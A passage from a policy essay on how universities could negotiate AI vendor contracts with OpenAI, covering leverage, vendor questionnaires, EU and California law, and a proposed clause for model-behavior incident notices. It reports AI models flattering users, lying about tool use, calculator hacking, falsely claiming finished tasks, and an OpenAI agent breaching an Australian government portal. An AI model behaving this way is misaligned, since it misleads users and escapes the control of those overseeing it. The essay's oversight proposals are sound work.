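Renewal dates also give a university leverage, but only if the vendor thinks the university might leave. CSU can cancel each year, the University of Colorado's agreement is renewable annually, and UC's new deal ends in December 2027. The provost stresses in CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (2026) that Colorado can reassess the agreement and use other tools. At CSU, chief information officer Ed Clark told Toczauer (2026), in *Can Universities Adopt AI Without Turning Students Into Experiments?*, that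 the university's AI advisory committee and its subcommittees had "unanimously recommended renewing the contract". If OpenAI knew this during the negotiations, it had little reason to make concessions.

CSU also had no affordable alternative when it first signed. Clark told Mashable that OpenAI quoted about $2 per student a month, a tenth of what other AI companies had quoted. At ten times the price, CSU would have paid $150 million for 2025–26 instead of $15 million.

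Buyers have more choice now. UCLA gives its students free access to Google's Gemini, according to the Daily Bruin. The University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing an expansion of their own AI systems, partly to save money and avoid data security risks, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). A university that runs its own model can keep the logs and decide when the model changes, but it has to do the safety testing itself.

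Universities could gain more leverage by buying together. CSU's renewal covers up to 675,000 people and UC's deal covers about 565,000, so a joint contract would cover up to about 1.24 million, not counting the community colleges. The campuses could also share lawyers and testers. UC already negotiates for its ten campuses together and completed a single supplier risk assessment for its 2024 agreement with OpenAI, according to the university.

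CSU's first contract is the best evidence that a university can get unusual terms. OpenAI agreed to report misuse of data within 72 hours, to accept outside accessibility tests, and even to change its information security plan at CSU's request. Universities have long experience with these subjects and ready-made clauses for them. CSU probably had no such clause for sycophancy, so OpenAI may never have had to refuse one.

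Steep discounts weaken a buyer's position. UC pays about $2 per person a year, so it can't expect much custom reporting. Vendors also prefer to give every customer the same terms, because separate promises are hard to track. This preference is a better argument against special inspections than against notices, since a vendor can send the same notice to everyone.

Buyers may also lack the right expertise. At UC and CSU, the people most likely to ask how a chatbot treats a distressed student had little say in the contract terms. UC's 2024 project team came mostly from IT, security and procurement. The leader of UC's Academic Senate wrote that the Senate learned of the final decision on the 2026 deal an hour before the public announcement. A vice president of CSU's student association told The Almanac that nobody had consulted the association or warned it about the contract.

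A buyer as large as CSU probably has enough leverage to get notice of serious changes in how OpenAI's models behave, but not an open-ended right to inspect them. A small college acting alone has little chance of getting either.

### The pop-ups CSU asked for

In 2025, CSU suggested automatic pop-ups for users who repeatedly showed troubling behavior. Neither CSU nor OpenAI seems to have announced what came of the suggestion.

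The closest thing OpenAI has introduced since is Trusted Contact, which began rolling out on May 7, 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). An adult user names a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person, and trained staff review the conversation. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat's text.

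OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature works only in personal accounts, not in Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces. A CSU student can therefore add a trusted contact on a free personal account but not on the account her university pays for.

OpenAI doesn't explain the exclusion. Human review of chats may conflict with the privacy that enterprise customers expect. But this wouldn't rule out CSU's idea, because software can show a pop-up without anyone reading the conversation.

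CSU made its suggestion about six months after the contract's 60-day window for adding terms had closed, so OpenAI had no obligation to act on it or even reply. At the May 2026 renewal, CSU could have asked for a term requiring OpenAI to provide the pop-ups by a certain date or explain in writing why it wouldn't. It's unclear whether CSU tried.

Informal talks can still give buyers useful advance notice of model changes. In 2025, OpenAI told CSU representatives that it planned to retire GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode, within about 60 days. But CSU had no right to that notice and couldn't count on getting it the next time.

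### The questionnaire universities send to vendors

Many American universities ask a vendor to complete the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) before they sign a contract. The education technology association EDUCAUSE and its partners maintain this standard questionnaire, which covers security, privacy and accessibility. A vendor can fill it in once and send it to hundreds of universities. Version 4, released in 2025, added questions about AI.

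Some of the questionnaire's questions are useful for investigating misbehavior. It asks whether the product keeps a log of AI use showing the user, date and action, whether the customer can turn AI features off, and whether what people type influences the model. It also asks about limits on what a language model can do by default, which matters for agents.

Most of the AI questions concern data, access and general risk management. A vendor could answer them all well and still sell a chatbot that flatters students. The vendor also writes the answers itself. They describe the product at the time of writing and are binding only if the contract makes them so.

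A university can fix part of this by attaching the completed questionnaire to the contract and requiring the vendor to report any answer that stops being true. It could also add a few questions of its own:

- Which kinds of misbehavior do you measure in production traffic, and how often?
- What were the rates for the current model and the one before it?
- Do these figures include education workspaces?
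- Whom do you tell when a rate rises?

Even the answer "we don't measure this" tells a buyer something about the vendor. If EDUCAUSE added such questions to the standard form, even small colleges would get answers without negotiating.

### What the law already requires

Several laws mention logs, audits or incident reports, but most were written for other situations, such as catastrophic accidents or bank failures.

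| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it cover an ordinary campus chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors and organizations that use the systems | A listed use, such as admissions or grading | No, unless the university uses it for one of these purposes |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | A serious incident | The model probably, but reports go to regulators |
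| EU model procurement clauses | Anyone who signs a contract containing them | The buyer's choice | Only if the buyer adopts them |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A "critical safety incident" | The model probably, but not ordinary bad replies |
| California's AB 2392 | CSU and the community colleges (UC is only asked to comply) | Buying a generative AI system | Yes |
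| US federal AI procurement rules | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | A federal purchase of AI | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | A contract for digital services | No |

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and both the vendor and the organization using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The vendor must monitor the system after its release and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. A serious incident includes death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

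An ordinary chatbot for essays and emails isn't high-risk. In education, the high-risk category covers AI intended for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, choosing a student's level of education or detecting prohibited behavior in exams. If Frankfurt School, the German business school that licenses ChatGPT Edu, used it to mark exams, the high-risk rules could apply. The school might also take on a vendor's duties, because it would have turned a general-purpose product into a high-risk one.

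Even then, the duties would not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the Act's incident rules, a university might also never see a report about the model its students use. An organization that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, but the vendor sends its own report to the authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and national regulators.

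The EU's model procurement clauses come closer to what a university needs. Procurement experts supported by the European Commission wrote them for public bodies that buy AI, and updated them in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and includes record-keeping and audits, while a lighter version is for other systems. Neither is mandatory. A university can copy the logging and audit clauses from the full version into a contract for an ordinary chatbot, though the vendor may object to providing high-risk safeguards at the price of a lower-risk system.

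### California's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include injuries or deaths from a stolen model or from loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

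A chatbot that encourages a student to stay home from class falls far below this threshold. Even a chatbot that contributed to one student's suicide would probably fall outside the definition unless the developer had lost control of it. The law also doesn't require the developer to tell its customers.

AB 2392 addresses the problem much more directly. CalMatters' *AB 2392* (2026) reproduces several versions of the bill, which became law on September 30, 2026. The law requires CSU and the community colleges to convene a working group on buying generative AI and training people to use it, and asks UC to take part. The group must include privacy experts, researchers, and representatives of students, faculty and labor unions. Its recommendations are due by January 1, 2028.

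The standards it develops must include several protections missing from CSU's contract. A vendor would need a "transparent incident reporting system" for harmful outputs. It would also have to detect users who intend to harm themselves or others and refer those cases to human reviewers. The AI system would need a documented risk assessment and regular audits, and couldn't put engagement ahead of accuracy through "excessive sycophancy".

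This is unusually direct, but the definition of sycophancy has a large gap. It covers only agreement or flattery "for the primary purpose of optimizing engagement". OpenAI described the flattery in the GPT-4o episode as a side effect of training changes, so a vendor could argue that such flattery was accidental and falls outside the definition. The working group would do better to base its standard on how often the chatbot flatters people, whatever the cause.

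The audit requirement is also ambiguous. It is in the same item as a rule that the system should collect only the data it needs, so a vendor could read it as requiring a privacy audit. The incident requirement doesn't specify who receives the reports or how soon. The working group could settle both points, but it only makes recommendations, and the law sets no deadline for adopting them.

Until the systems adopt standards, CSU and the community colleges must send the legislature a report on any new systemwide contract. The report must describe how they evaluated the product, including any risk assessment they did and any competing products they considered. An earlier version of the bill required the report before signing, but the final version allows it up to 60 days after, when the buyer has lost most of its bargaining power.

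Most California laws signed in a given year take effect the following January, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2392* (2026). CSU's renewal and UC's new deal both came earlier, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to them. But the recommendations are due about 18 months before CSU's three-year contract runs out. CSU has the right to cancel each year, and it could use that right to ask OpenAI to accept the recommendations before the contract ends.

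In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend new certifications for AI vendors that want state contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The order isn't enforceable by itself but directs agencies to take steps that will bind companies, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. CSU and UC do their own purchasing, so they would probably have to adopt the certifications separately.

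In September, Newsom signed two bills that set standards for outside audits and assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Such standards could help a university specify what a competent audit involves, but the university would still need a contract or another law that entitles it to an audit.

### Rules for federal agencies and banks

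US federal agencies buy AI under two memos from the White House budget office. The first, M-25-22 from April 2025, tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor an AI system's performance and risks over time. It also encourages terms that require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features.

The second, M-26-04 from December 2025, applies to large language models. It follows a presidential order calling for such models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies must put these principles into their contracts and give users a way to report replies that violate them. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model.

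This order establishes that a buyer can make a model's behavior a condition of a contract, though many people will object to the politics behind it, and neutrality is at least as hard to judge as flattery. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty, and OpenAI already measures how often its models hide it.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration also proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The draft mostly concerns the ownership and protection of government data. None of these federal rules covers a university's own purchases, though a university could borrow the wording.

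European banks have much stronger audit rights. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts for digital services, which would include a hosted chatbot. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its regulator or an outside auditor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The vendor must also report developments that could seriously affect its ability to provide the service. A chatbot that only drafts emails might not count as supporting a critical or important function, but one that helps decide on loans probably would.

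DORA protects banks from technology failures, so its audits may not check for flattery, just as security audits don't. It is mainly useful to a university as a precedent. An AI vendor that wants European banks to use its product for important work has to accept inspections, so it can't plausibly tell a university that they are impossible. It can still say that they cost too much for a customer paying $20 per person.

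### Checking an AI's work in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

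Utah could set these conditions because Nolla needed the state's approval. A university can't forbid OpenAI to operate, but it can decide how quickly to trust an agent on the university's systems. For example, staff in a financial aid office could approve an agent's first 100 changes to student records, review the next 400 after they are made, and then check a sample each week.

This would catch common mistakes but miss many rare ones. If reviewers found no errors in the first 100 changes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 changes without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. The same approach works less well for a general chatbot, because 500 good answers about essays are weak evidence of how it will handle a question about suicide.

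The agent's good record also shouldn't carry over when the vendor replaces the model, because the new model might make mistakes that the old one never did. The university should start the review again, perhaps with a shorter first stage. It can't do that if the contract lets the vendor change models without notice.

### Months without notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

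The delay matters because an organization that doesn't know about a breach can't check which records the agent reached, warn anyone or close the security gap. The dates alone don't show when OpenAI found out. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the news months earlier if the company knew in June, but would have made little difference if it noticed only in September. In that case, OpenAI mainly needed to monitor its agents better.

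A customer contract also protects only the customer. Any organization with a website could be in Australia's position, even if it has never bought anything from OpenAI, and would need a law to guarantee that it is notified. A university that does have a contract should make sure the notice clause covers its systems even when the agent is working for somebody else.

### A clause for model-behavior incidents

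A workable clause needs triggers that a vendor can recognize without guessing what the customer would consider serious. It could cover three kinds of event:

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| A reply or an agent's action appears to have contributed to a death, a serious injury, or an unauthorized change to or access to the customer's systems | 72 hours after the vendor's staff record it as a possible incident |
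| The rate of a listed behavior doubles, or rises by 50 per 100,000 replies, compared with the previous model or the same month a year earlier | 10 business days after the measurement |
| The vendor withdraws a model, or changes its training or instructions, to correct harmful behavior | One business day after the decision |

The listed behaviors should be ones the vendor can already measure, such as sycophancy, emotional reliance, inventing facts, reinforcing a distressed user's harmful beliefs, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The vendor would have to measure each at least monthly, including in education workspaces where its data terms allow.

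The second trigger would have failed in the GPT-4o episode because OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy at the time, so the clause has to require measurement as well as notice. Under the third trigger, CSU would have heard within a day or two of OpenAI's first fix and could have warned students to be wary of recent advice.

OpenAI's published rates provide another test. Lying about tools, calculator hacking and emotional reliance all more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Invented facts rose by only a fifth, but the increase of 54 per 100,000 replies would be enough to trigger a notice. Reinforcement of delusional beliefs rose by about half from a very low rate, which wouldn't trigger one. A buyer might reasonably want a lower threshold for behavior this dangerous.

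The notice should state which model was involved, when the customer's users had access to it, and what it did wrong. It should give the rates before and after, the number of replies in the sample, and the types of account they came from. The vendor should also explain what it is doing about the problem and what the university should tell its users. If some facts aren't known by the deadline, the vendor can send them later.

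None of this requires students' names or the text of their conversations. The vendor should report totals and leave out groups of fewer than ten people. It should release a transcript only if the user agrees or the law requires it. The university should promise not to use notices to discipline anyone. Emergencies involving a particular student need a separate procedure, because they raise the privacy problems that make universities reluctant to monitor chats.

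The vendor should also preserve the relevant test results and system records for at least 90 days after a notice. For an agent, these should include the responses it received from other software. If the university and the vendor disagree about what happened, an independent reviewer could examine this evidence and report the conclusion to both. That audit would be much narrower than DORA's and probably easier to negotiate.

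### What vendors would object to

Cost is a fair objection when the contract is cheap. If the extra measurement and reporting took one analyst at $200,000 a year, that would be about 1.5% of CSU's annual fee but 17% of UC's. But the cost per customer would be tiny if the vendor sent the same notices to all its education customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already use classifiers to measure several kinds of misbehavior in consumer conversations, so they could build on existing tools. An independent review would cost more, and the customer could agree to pay for it unless the reviewer found that the vendor had broken the contract.

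Trade secrets are a weaker objection to notices than to inspections, because a vendor can tell a university that a model has become more flattering without revealing how the model was trained. OpenAI has published error rates for its models, so it would be hard to argue that all such figures are secret. Some details of a safety weakness could help people exploit it, so the clause could let the vendor withhold those until it has a fix. But the university must be free to warn its users in plain language, because a notice that only its legal department is allowed to read won't protect students.

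Vendors have a good reason to refuse access to other customers' conversations. The clause avoids this problem because it entitles the university to rates from other accounts but not to their logs. An independent reviewer might need to see more. DORA addresses this for banks by letting a bank and its vendor agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other clients' rights. For a chatbot, a reviewer could run the university's own test questions on the old and new models without opening another customer's data.

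The objection that triggers are vague is harder to answer. "Appears to have contributed to a serious injury" leaves room for argument. A vendor's lawyers may also worry that sending a notice amounts to admitting fault, so the clause should state that it doesn't. The vendor might still wait for a lawyer to review a complaint before recording it as a possible incident. A university could limit this delay by giving students and staff a way to report harm, and starting the 72-hour period when the university forwards a report.

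Numerical triggers are clearer, but chance can set them off. OpenAI's rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, so the clause should compare four-week averages and set a minimum sample. If each period had 200,000 replies and emotional reliance doubled from its GPT-5.2 rate, the count would rise from about 25 cases to about 50, which is unlikely to be chance. Rarer behavior would need a larger sample.

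A vendor could also meet the numerical test without improving anything, for example by switching to a more lenient classifier. To prevent this, the parties should fix the grading instructions in advance, as OpenAI's researchers did when they tested their own forecasts. If the vendor needs to change the instructions, it should regrade both the old and new models using the same version of them.

The comparison with the previous year guards against gradual change. If the clause compared each model only with the one before, the vendor would not have to disclose a behavior that started at 2 cases per 100,000 replies and grew by 90% with each of four releases, even though it would end up at 13 times its original rate.
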